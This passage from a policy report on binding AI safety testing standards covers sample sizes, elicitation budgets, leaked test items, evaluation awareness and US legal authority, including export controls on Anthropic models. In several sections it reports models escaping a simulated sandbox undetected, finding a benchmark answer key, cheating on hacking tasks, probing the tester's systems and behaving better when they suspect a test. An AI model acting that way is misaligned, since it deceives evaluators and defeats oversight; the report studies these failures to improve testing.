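Auditing is a closer parallel to AI evaluation than medicine is. Auditors and AI evaluators are both paid or employed by the maker of the product they examine, but they examine it for the benefit of people outside the company. In both fields, an outside inspector can repeat some of the work. SEP-1 told doctors how to treat patients, whereas the example rule would tell developers how to test but leave them free to build safeguards however they liked.

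A failed test would have harsher consequences, though. An audit deficiency appears in a report long after investors have received the accounts, and for years a low SEP-1 score did not reduce a hospital's federal payments. Under the example rule, one failure in 299 stops a release. CMS could have tolerated errors in SEP-1 while it collected data, but an error in the example rule would hold back a good model on the first day. A trial period without penalties would make the rule's introduction more like that of these earlier measures.

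The small number of cases is a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues had more than a million admissions and could still only narrow the benefit to between 1.0 and 5.4 percentage points. A regulator of frontier AI may see a few dozen models a year, and the disasters it most wants to prevent may never have happened. It could not compare deaths before and after a rule, so it would have to rely on intermediate figures such as pass rates. Under SEP-1, figures of that kind rose while mortality did not change.

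Comparison groups for AI rules are also scarce. Researchers could compare New York with Florida because patients in Florida did not receive New York's protocol. AI developers sell the same model in both states, so a rule in one changes what everyone gets. The regulator could instead compare kinds of misuse, applying the hidden test to cyberattack requests first and to biological ones a year later, then checking whether safeguards improved faster in the area being tested. Developers would probably strengthen both at once if they knew the second test was coming, which would make any difference harder to detect.

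Sepsis also does not adapt to a hospital's protocol, so a fixed protocol can stay useful for years if the science holds. But people who misuse AI do adapt, and developers can train a model to refuse the types of request they expect in the government's tests. A fixed set of 299 requests would therefore lose value with every round of testing, even if none leaked.

Nearly all the corrections in these cases were toward looser rules. The audit board loosened its standard on internal controls, CMS lengthened the pneumonia deadline, and specialists asked CMS to narrow SEP-1. These changes were mostly sensible, but they came about because the people burdened by strict rules knew it and complained. A developer whose model is on hold will complain too, but the people endangered by a model that wrongly passes will not know to complain until it is too late. A regulator that waits for complaints will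 therefore hear mainly reasons to relax the test. It would need to look for false passes itself, for example by paying outside experts to attack models that have already passed.

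## Writing a testing standard that improves on practice

Auditing Standard 2 dictated too much of the auditor's method, and the four-hour pneumonia target measured the wrong thing. The drafter of an AI testing standard can make either mistake in seven choices: which risk to test for, what to measure, how much failure to tolerate, which method to use, who does the testing, what to report and when to review the standard. Each choice can be written into law or left to practitioners. Broadly, the law should settle what the public will tolerate and practitioners should settle what works, though these questions are harder to separate than they seem.

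### The risk and the quantity measured

The law should name the harm, such as help with building a biological weapon, because deciding which harms justify holding back a product is a political choice. It should leave the particular techniques to specialists, because a statutory list of dangerous techniques would go out of date and attackers could use it.

The invented example rule is too vague on this point because it covers "misuse requests", which could mean anything from phishing emails to nerve agents. Suppose the hidden set covers ten kinds of misuse equally, with about 30 requests for each. Thirty clean results for one kind show only that its failure rate is below about 10%. To claim a rate below 1% for biological weapons, a regulator needs clean results on 299 requests about them.

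A failure rate can depend heavily on which cases are included in the denominator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Including them lowers the rate to about 16%. The higher figure is a better measure of the model's ability to escape undetected, and the lower one is a better measure of how often it does so.

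The drafter also has to define a trial, including how many times to run each prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 prompts. With five runs per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one failure, and with 150 runs, 1,554 did. The overall failure rate hardly changed, so a regulator who looked only at that rate would have missed the additional failing prompts.

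If a request gets a harmful answer once in 50 tries on average, a tester who asks once will see nothing wrong 98% of the time, but an attacker who asks 150 times will get a harmful answer about 95% of the time. Failures also cluster on particular prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three tries, while several prompts failed every time. The result of a short test therefore depends heavily on whether it includes one of the prompts that often fail.

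The law, or a binding annex to it, should define what counts as a trial and as a failure, partly because American courts expect a mandatory test to be objective. The example rule would need to specify how many times the tester submits each request and whether one harmful answer in ten tries counts as a failure. Practitioners can write the detailed marking guide, since they know which answers would help an attacker.

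### The tolerated level of failure

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the requests in a pool, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance that the model handles all n safely is (1 − p)^n. If the tester sees no failures, any value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely is hard to believe. By convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the upper limit on p is the solution of

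(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For 50 requests, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058. Fifty clean results therefore support the claim "below 5.8%" and nothing stronger. To support "below 1%", the tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 requests. Supporting "below 0.1%" would take 2,995 requests.

A rule can also allow one or two failures if it requires a larger sample. Every test in this table supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

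| Failures allowed | Requests needed | Chance that a model failing on 0.1% of requests passes | Failure rate at which a model passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 299 | 74% | 0.017% |
| **1** | 473 | 92% | 0.075% |
| **2** | 628 | 97% | 0.13% |

The example rule states a tolerance of one failure in 100, but the last column shows that a developer that wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a model that fails only about once in 5,800 requests. Allowing one failure in 473 would hold back far fewer good models and be slightly better at catching bad ones. A regulator may still have a respectable political reason, though not a statistical one, to prefer zero: it would otherwise have to explain why it cleared a model that had just given a dangerous answer.

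The rule must fix the number of requests before testing starts, whichever row the drafter picks. If a developer could, after one failure in 299 requests, extend the test to 473, a model that fails on 1% of requests would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

#### When requests resemble one another

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes common ways that tests break this assumption, such as asking several questions about one passage or translating one question into many languages. A test author who runs out of ideas will create much the same problem by rewording existing questions.

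Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when results within a group are correlated. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. For groups of equal size, the design effect is roughly 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within the group. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

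Suppose the 299 requests come in groups of ten near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 299 requests provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. Fifty-four results without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 5.4%, compared with 5.8% for the developer's original 50. The regulator would have overridden professional practice and imposed six times as much testing, but learned almost nothing more. To support a claim of "below 1%", it would need about 1,645 requests grouped this way. The formula is only an approximation for a test that allows no failures, but the effective number of independent requests in the original 299 must lie between 30, if every group behaves as one request, and 299.

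The drafter should set the minimum as a number of separate test ideas, each written independently, and treat reworded versions as extra tries at the same idea. Nobody can estimate the correlation between tries from a run without failures, so whoever maintains the test set would have to run it on older, weaker models that do fail and publish the result.

#### Who should choose the number

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. A technical body then checks whether the system stays below that probability. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents that society accepts in exchange for mobility, though it does not make every driver safe. At present, developers set the acceptable failure rate privately when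 they decide that a model is ready.

Levy and Perl use two existing tools for the second step. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records, for each copy, the model's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA calculates the chance that an altered copy produces an error. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system and borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they have not certified a real braking system.

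The division is right in principle, and it would improve on most current law by forcing somebody to state the tolerated rate in public. But the technical step is less neutral than it appears, because a technical body could make release far harder without changing that rate, simply by choosing a conservative statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality works for almost any kind of score, but it is conservative. Even if a model never failed, the inequality would require 14,979 requests to support a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence, about fifty times the 299 required by the exact calculation. For one in a billion at 99% confidence, it would require more than two billion billion samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality may force developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

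An authority that sets the tolerated rate should therefore also set the confidence level, and should ask how many good models each proposed method would hold back. Technicians can choose the formula within those limits.

#### When attackers choose the requests

An average failure rate is informative only if the requests in the test resemble the requests the model will get. Engineers can estimate how often Levy and Perl's braking system will encounter glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They weight the failure rate for each condition by its frequency, add up the results, and compare the total with the limit. But someone attacking a language model looks for its weakest point and keeps using it, rather than sampling requests at random.

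Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of the request types that a regulator can think of and always answers the other 0.5%. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, below the example rule's 1% limit. But an attacker who finds one of those types succeeds every time, and can post it online for others. Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their scheme largely for this reason. They also concede that the scheme suits images better than text, because a language model's scores often do not follow the bell curve that RoMA requires when testers add random typing errors to its input.

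Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones is difficult. In a pilot for *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), 2,000 prompts per condition yielded only 100 extreme results to extrapolate from, below the study's own minimum of 500. All four conditions still passed the Anderson–Darling test, a check of fit that RoMA also uses, and a regulator could have taken that pass as proof that the estimate was sound.

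For deliberate misuse, it is better to measure the effort an attack takes. AISI already measures how long its experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though testers could still get round every system's safeguards. If every system can eventually be broken, a law that allowed no successful attacks would ban them all. A law could instead require safeguards to withstand a team with specified skills, tools and access for a specified number of hours.

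The time an attack takes is an imperfect measure, because experts differ, a single team may be lucky, and a second attacker can reuse what the first spent hours finding. But it does increase when a developer repairs the weakest point, whereas an average may hardly change. The example rule would be stronger if it required both a random sample, to catch ordinary lapses, and a timed attack, to look for the gap the sample is likely to miss.

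### Fixed methods, required outcomes and equivalence clauses

A standard can prescribe a method ("run these 299 requests") or an outcome ("show that the failure rate is below 1%"). A fixed method is easy to enforce and lets the public compare models, but it limits testing to what the drafter knew at the time. Levy and Perl favour prescribing outcomes, which leaves developers free to find better tests.

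With aircraft or medicines, a regulator can eventually check an outcome against crashes or deaths. The failure rate of an AI safeguard is visible mainly through tests, so if a law required only an outcome, developers and regulators would argue about whose test counts. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has this difficulty. It requires signatories to match the state of the art unless they can rule out the risk "conclusively" with a less advanced method. That exception sensibly spares small models that plainly cannot do the dangerous task, but developers and regulators can still disagree about what counts as conclusive.

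It is better to put the outcome in the law and a reference method in an annex that the regulator can amend, with an equivalence clause that lets a developer use another method if it proves that method is at least as good. The EU has a loose version of this clause, since providers may ignore the Code of Practice and show compliance "through other appropriate methods" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

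The standard needs to define "at least as good", or developers will use the clause to return to their old practice. For the example rule, the natural definition is that the alternative must also have at least a 95% chance of catching a model that fails on 1% of requests. A developer could show this on models whose safeguards the regulator has weakened by a known amount. If the alternative caught all 59 of 59 such models, that would support a catch rate above 95% with 95% confidence. The alternative should also hold back no more good models than the reference method does. Otherwise the regulator could approve a worse test that catches bad models only because it is stricter with all models.

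Few companies could afford to prepare 59 weakened models, so the regulator could prepare them once and lend them to anyone with a serious proposal. It should answer each proposal within a fixed time and publish the methods it accepts, so that a small developer can use a test that a large one paid to validate. Some accepted alternatives will eventually become the reference method, which is a good way to correct the law through professional practice.

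### How a mandated test goes wrong

Evaluators already struggle with each of the problems below in voluntary tests. A mandate makes them worse, because passing becomes valuable and everyone uses the same test.

#### Weak elicitation

When AISI compares models on hacking tasks, it limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, and the newest models benefit most from the extra tokens.

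A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is a sign that a larger budget would raise it further. A standard should therefore require results at two or more budgets. The lower budget can stay fixed for comparison, and the higher one should match what a serious attacker could spend. The EU Code already calls for elicitation as strong as a realistic attacker's, with examples including extra computing, tools and retraining, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

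If the score never levels off, testers should report it as a minimum. When two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the result. A typical successful run by the newer model cost $168, so a rule that capped testers at that sum would make sense only if attackers had very little money.

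#### Leaked items and cheating

The type of error a leak causes depends on the test. A leaked safeguard test makes a model look safer than it is and produces a false pass. A stolen answer in a capability test makes the model look more capable than it is, which may produce a false hold.

Answers can leak during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's March 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, often by searching the internet for solutions. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own systems.

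Testers can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The standard should require people to review the full record of the model's actions, with help from software, and should let the tester cancel a result. A much better score on old requests than on new ones of the same difficulty is a sign that the old ones have leaked. The keeper of the hidden set should include some new requests in every round to allow this comparison, and retire the old ones when a gap appears.

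#### Training to the test

Developers are supposed to train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the regulator wants some training to the test. It becomes a problem when the model learns to recognize the test's style instead of the underlying danger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what a model learns about evaluations during training may make it behave more safely in them, even when it never mentions being evaluated.

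A regulator can check for training on the test format by changing the form of the requests. If a model refuses 299 direct questions but answers the same questions inside a long coding task, the developer has trained it on the format. The law should state the kinds of harm it covers and leave the format of each test round unannounced. A ban on training with official test items is worth including, though hard to enforce, but it should not extend to similar requests, because developers need to train on those to repair their safeguards.

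#### Saturation

AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The test therefore separates the older model from the newer ones, but it gives little idea of how much the newer ones differ in ability or what either could do against a harder target.

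A capability test is close to saturation when the best models succeed on nearly every run. El Filali and Bedar relay advice that leading models should at first score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. A regulator therefore has to build the next test while the current one still looks too hard. The law can require the regulator to keep a harder test in reserve and start using it once models from, say, two developers have passed the current one.

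Universal success is harder to interpret in a safeguard test because it is the goal. Attacks by outside experts can show whether the safeguards are good or the test requests were just easy to block.

#### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

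Models that consider whether they are being tested sometimes, but not always, behave differently as a result. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe stronger evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, which altered a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed thoughts about testing and fell when they added such thoughts.

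Models that are aware of being tested can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reasoned a lot about what evaluators wanted, yet heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Because awareness can skew results in either direction, a regulator cannot correct for it by adding a standard margin. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for ranking models even where the measured rates were wrong, but a pass mark depends on those rates being accurate.

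Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use the Evaluation Differential, and they prove that no average score can reveal it. A model that behaves perfectly in test-like settings and always badly in ordinary ones averages 50% across the two, as does a model that behaves well half the time in both. They also show how a model can pass a test but exceed the legal limit in ordinary use. If the limit is 10% and a model schemes in 5% of test episodes, it passes, but if the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

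The most obvious sign that a model knows it is being tested is that it mentions the test, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that such remarks give only a lower limit on awareness. Researchers can also look for signs inside the model. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised a test on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% in real conversations. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need this kind of access, and that without it governments may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control.

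A standard can address this by requiring testers to run each request in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that copies ordinary use, and to report both results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use, so this is feasible, though OpenAI warns that a setting that one generation of models cannot tell from real use may look artificial to the next. To distinguish a 1% failure rate in one setting from a 3% rate in the other with reasonable reliability, a tester needs more than 750 requests in each. Applying the pass mark to the realistic setting alone and using the other result as a warning needs fewer requests.

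Developers should also have to report how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic published the 43% figure voluntarily, and a law that punished such disclosures would soon lead developers to make fewer of them. Requiring every developer to publish both the rate and the estimated effect would avoid that.

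### The tester and the report

The law should decide who may test, because developers have reason to bargain over testers' independence and access. Practitioners can decide how to staff and organise the work. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating writing the specification from building the tools and from running the evaluation. AI companies could pay for shared tools, but their money should not influence the definition of "safe".

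Governments can also give one office too much authority. Under the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead. The centres take no money from developers and already have secure facilities.

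The example rule has the same weakness if one agency writes the hidden requests, marks the answers and stops the release. A second body should do the marking. If a developer disputes a failure, a security-cleared reviewer employed by neither side could read the request and decide whether the answer was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues would go further, letting intelligence agencies help design the tests but not having the government write them. That would rule out a hidden set written by the government, but a research centre could write one with the agencies' advice.

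Reporting rules are easy to write into law and rarely go out of date. An evaluation report should give the exact model version, the number of tries per request, the computing budget, the number of refused or cancelled episodes, and the result in each setting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities.

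The law should also limit what a developer may claim after testing. Passing the example rule justifies a statement such as "this version failed on none of 299 requests drawn from the March set, at one try each". Developers will prefer to market the model as "government-certified safe", which claims much more than the test showed.

### Expiry dates and review triggers

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a year-old capability test may consist of tasks that the leading models complete easily. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a standards body should certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single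 snapshot, and should admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

An expiry date forces the regulator to review the rule, but the drafter has to specify what expires. If the whole rule lapses and the agency is late with a replacement, developers may go back to testing with 50 requests just as models have become more dangerous. It is safer to let the parts expire separately. The duty to test can be permanent, while the question set expires after a year and the sample size and pass mark after two or three. If a replacement is late, the expiring part can stay in force for a short fixed period. The exact periods matter less than making the parts that go out of date fastest expire first.

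A developer's pass should also lapse when the model changes, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit conclusions. The Decoder reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but the later version also solved an industrial simulation that the earlier one never had. A rule that required tests only for models with new names would not have covered this change. Retraining, a new tool or a much larger computing budget should each require at least a short retest.

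Dates alone are too slow for a leak or a new kind of attack, so the standard also needs events that trigger a review. METR (2025) takes this approach in its template for developers' own frameworks, which sets points for lighter and fuller evaluations and separate triggers for reassessing the framework itself. For the example rule, suitable triggers would be:

- an outside expert gets dangerous help from a model that has passed
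- scores on old and new requests diverge by more than a stated amount
- every model passes for two rounds in a row
- reviewers overturn more than a stated share of failures
- the regulator accepts an alternative method that catches more bad models or holds back fewer good ones.

The regulator should have to open a review when any of these occurs, and publish its reasons if it leaves the standard unchanged. Complaints will come mainly from developers, so the law should also let any outside researcher submit evidence of false passes and require the regulator to respond.

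## Who can make a testing standard binding in the United States

A standard becomes binding only when someone with legal authority imposes it. As of December 2026, no federal agency has clear authority to make developers pass a safety test before they release a model. An official who wanted this report's hypothetical rule could recommend it, negotiate it or write it into a purchasing contract, but could not impose it on all developers. In June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress designed for goods and technology leaving the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The department had not published any test for the models to pass.

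### Six instruments and the authority each needs

The table runs from the weakest instrument to the strongest, judged by how hard a developer would find it to refuse.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Authority needed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guidance** | Nobody | An agency's general mission | NIST's testing practices |
| **Testing agreement** | Developers that sign | The developer's consent | Agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre; the June framework |
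| **Procurement condition** | Developers that sell to the government | Existing purchasing law | Used to require political neutrality |
| **Rule** | A whole class of developers | A statute that delegates the power | None for frontier testing; proposed in Congress |
| **Licence** | Anyone who wants to do the licensed activity | A statute that forbids the activity without permission | Export licences only |
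| **Emergency order** | The developer it names | A statute that allows action before the usual procedure | Proposed in Congress |

NIST could recommend 299 requests without asking Congress, but developers could ignore the recommendation. Some would follow it anyway, because a company that was later sued would find it awkward to explain why it tested less than the government suggested.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST, works by voluntary agreement. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's staff can test a model and tell the developer what they found, but they cannot demand a model that a developer withholds or stop a release. A developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a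 statute would require. But testers who need the developer's permission have a reason to be lenient, and a developer that expected to fail the 299 requests could decline to run them.

The government can set conditions on what it buys under existing purchasing law. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An agency could similarly try to make the example rule a condition of its contracts. But a developer could turn down the contract and sell the model to everyone else, so the condition would protect federal offices better than it would protect the public.

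A rule binds developers whether or not they want federal business. An agency can make one only if a statute gives it power over the subject, and it normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. A licensing requirement goes further by making the activity illegal until an official permits it. The difference matters most when officials are slow. If a regulator takes six months to write a rule, developers can keep releasing models in the meantime, but if a licensing office takes six months over an application, the model stays off the market.

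Emergency orders let officials act on incomplete evidence, sometimes before hearing from the developer. A statute that authorizes these orders therefore needs to limit how long they last and give the developer a hearing soon after an order is issued.

### The voluntary framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order disclaims any mandatory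 licensing or preclearance.

The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was mediocre at hacking.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners, although some news reports described them as a review before public release. The order never defines "trusted partners" and sets no deadline for general release after they get early access, so the government and a developer could limit a model to those partners indefinitely. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made the scheme mandatory, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

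The White House still has not disclosed the framework it finished in August. The large developers that helped design it presumably know what it requires, but new competitors cannot prepare for it, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike.

### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped relying on consent. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable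 5* (2026), the department gave no specific details of its security concern in the letter.

The government did not publish its reasons. The fullest account came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that could give an attacker a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused.

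Anthropic gave a very different account, describing a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor software flaws. The government had known about the flaws before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

A test could have settled much of this disagreement. Testers could have tried the same attack on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, given both sets of answers to experienced hackers, and measured how much each set helped them. The government may have run a similar test privately, but it published no result, and it reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities.

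#### The legal basis

The department did not publish the letter or identify its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the most likely source is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that Act, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security said the method was not new, but called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

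It is doubtful whether export law reaches a chatbot at all. Rozenshtein, who considers the legal theory at least plausible, separates three things that the department might have been controlling:

- The weights, meaning the billions of numbers that make up a model, are technology in the ordinary legal sense. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and hardly any customers.
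- The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, and would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them.
- Remote use of the model is what the order appears to have covered, and it has the weakest legal footing. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law fell short.

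Tech Policy Press similarly argues that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in place. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the expanded reading of the law worried developers and their customers. The two sides negotiated a settlement, which left the legal question open.

#### The terms of release

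In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some access to Mythos 5, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). A small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access first. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted all the controls, citing an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-law term for the chance that a product reaches the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

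In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW adds that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the three commitments is a test result, and a competitor could not learn from them how strong its own safeguards had to be.

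*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the decision arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold supported it, and objected that acting after release disrupted customers everywhere. Rozenshtein likewise called the letter "standardless". Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, which the company was still fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

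The government can reasonably defend acting quickly, because officials cannot spend months on a rule if they learn that a model already on sale can give attackers a working weapon. But they could have acted just as fast and still published, within days, what the safeguards had failed to stop and what Anthropic had to show before the models could return.

The example rule would probably not have prevented the episode, because a model can refuse 299 sampled requests and still comply when an attacker uses one unusual technique. An emergency power needs its own standard, which might be based on whether a second team can reproduce the attack and how much more the model helps an attacker than models and tools already on the market do.

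#### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party and a frequent critic of Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

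OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence of a licensing system than one company's agreement to one request would normally be. The government in effect delayed a release without having to use any legal power, which also meant that OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge.

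### What the FRONTIER Act would authorise

Congress could supply the missing authority. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place duties on three groups of developers, each of which also has the duties of the groups before it:

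- Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had.
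- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill also requires the thresholds to capture the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, and requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency. As algorithms improve, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. If such a model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

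#### Room to depart from practice

Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after public notice and comment, and then review them at least once a year. These requirements are the main way the bill would allow government standards to override professional practice. They must cover a list of topics "at a minimum", so the Under Secretary could add others. The Under Secretary could plausibly require every framework to provide for at least 299 misuse requests where developers now run 50.

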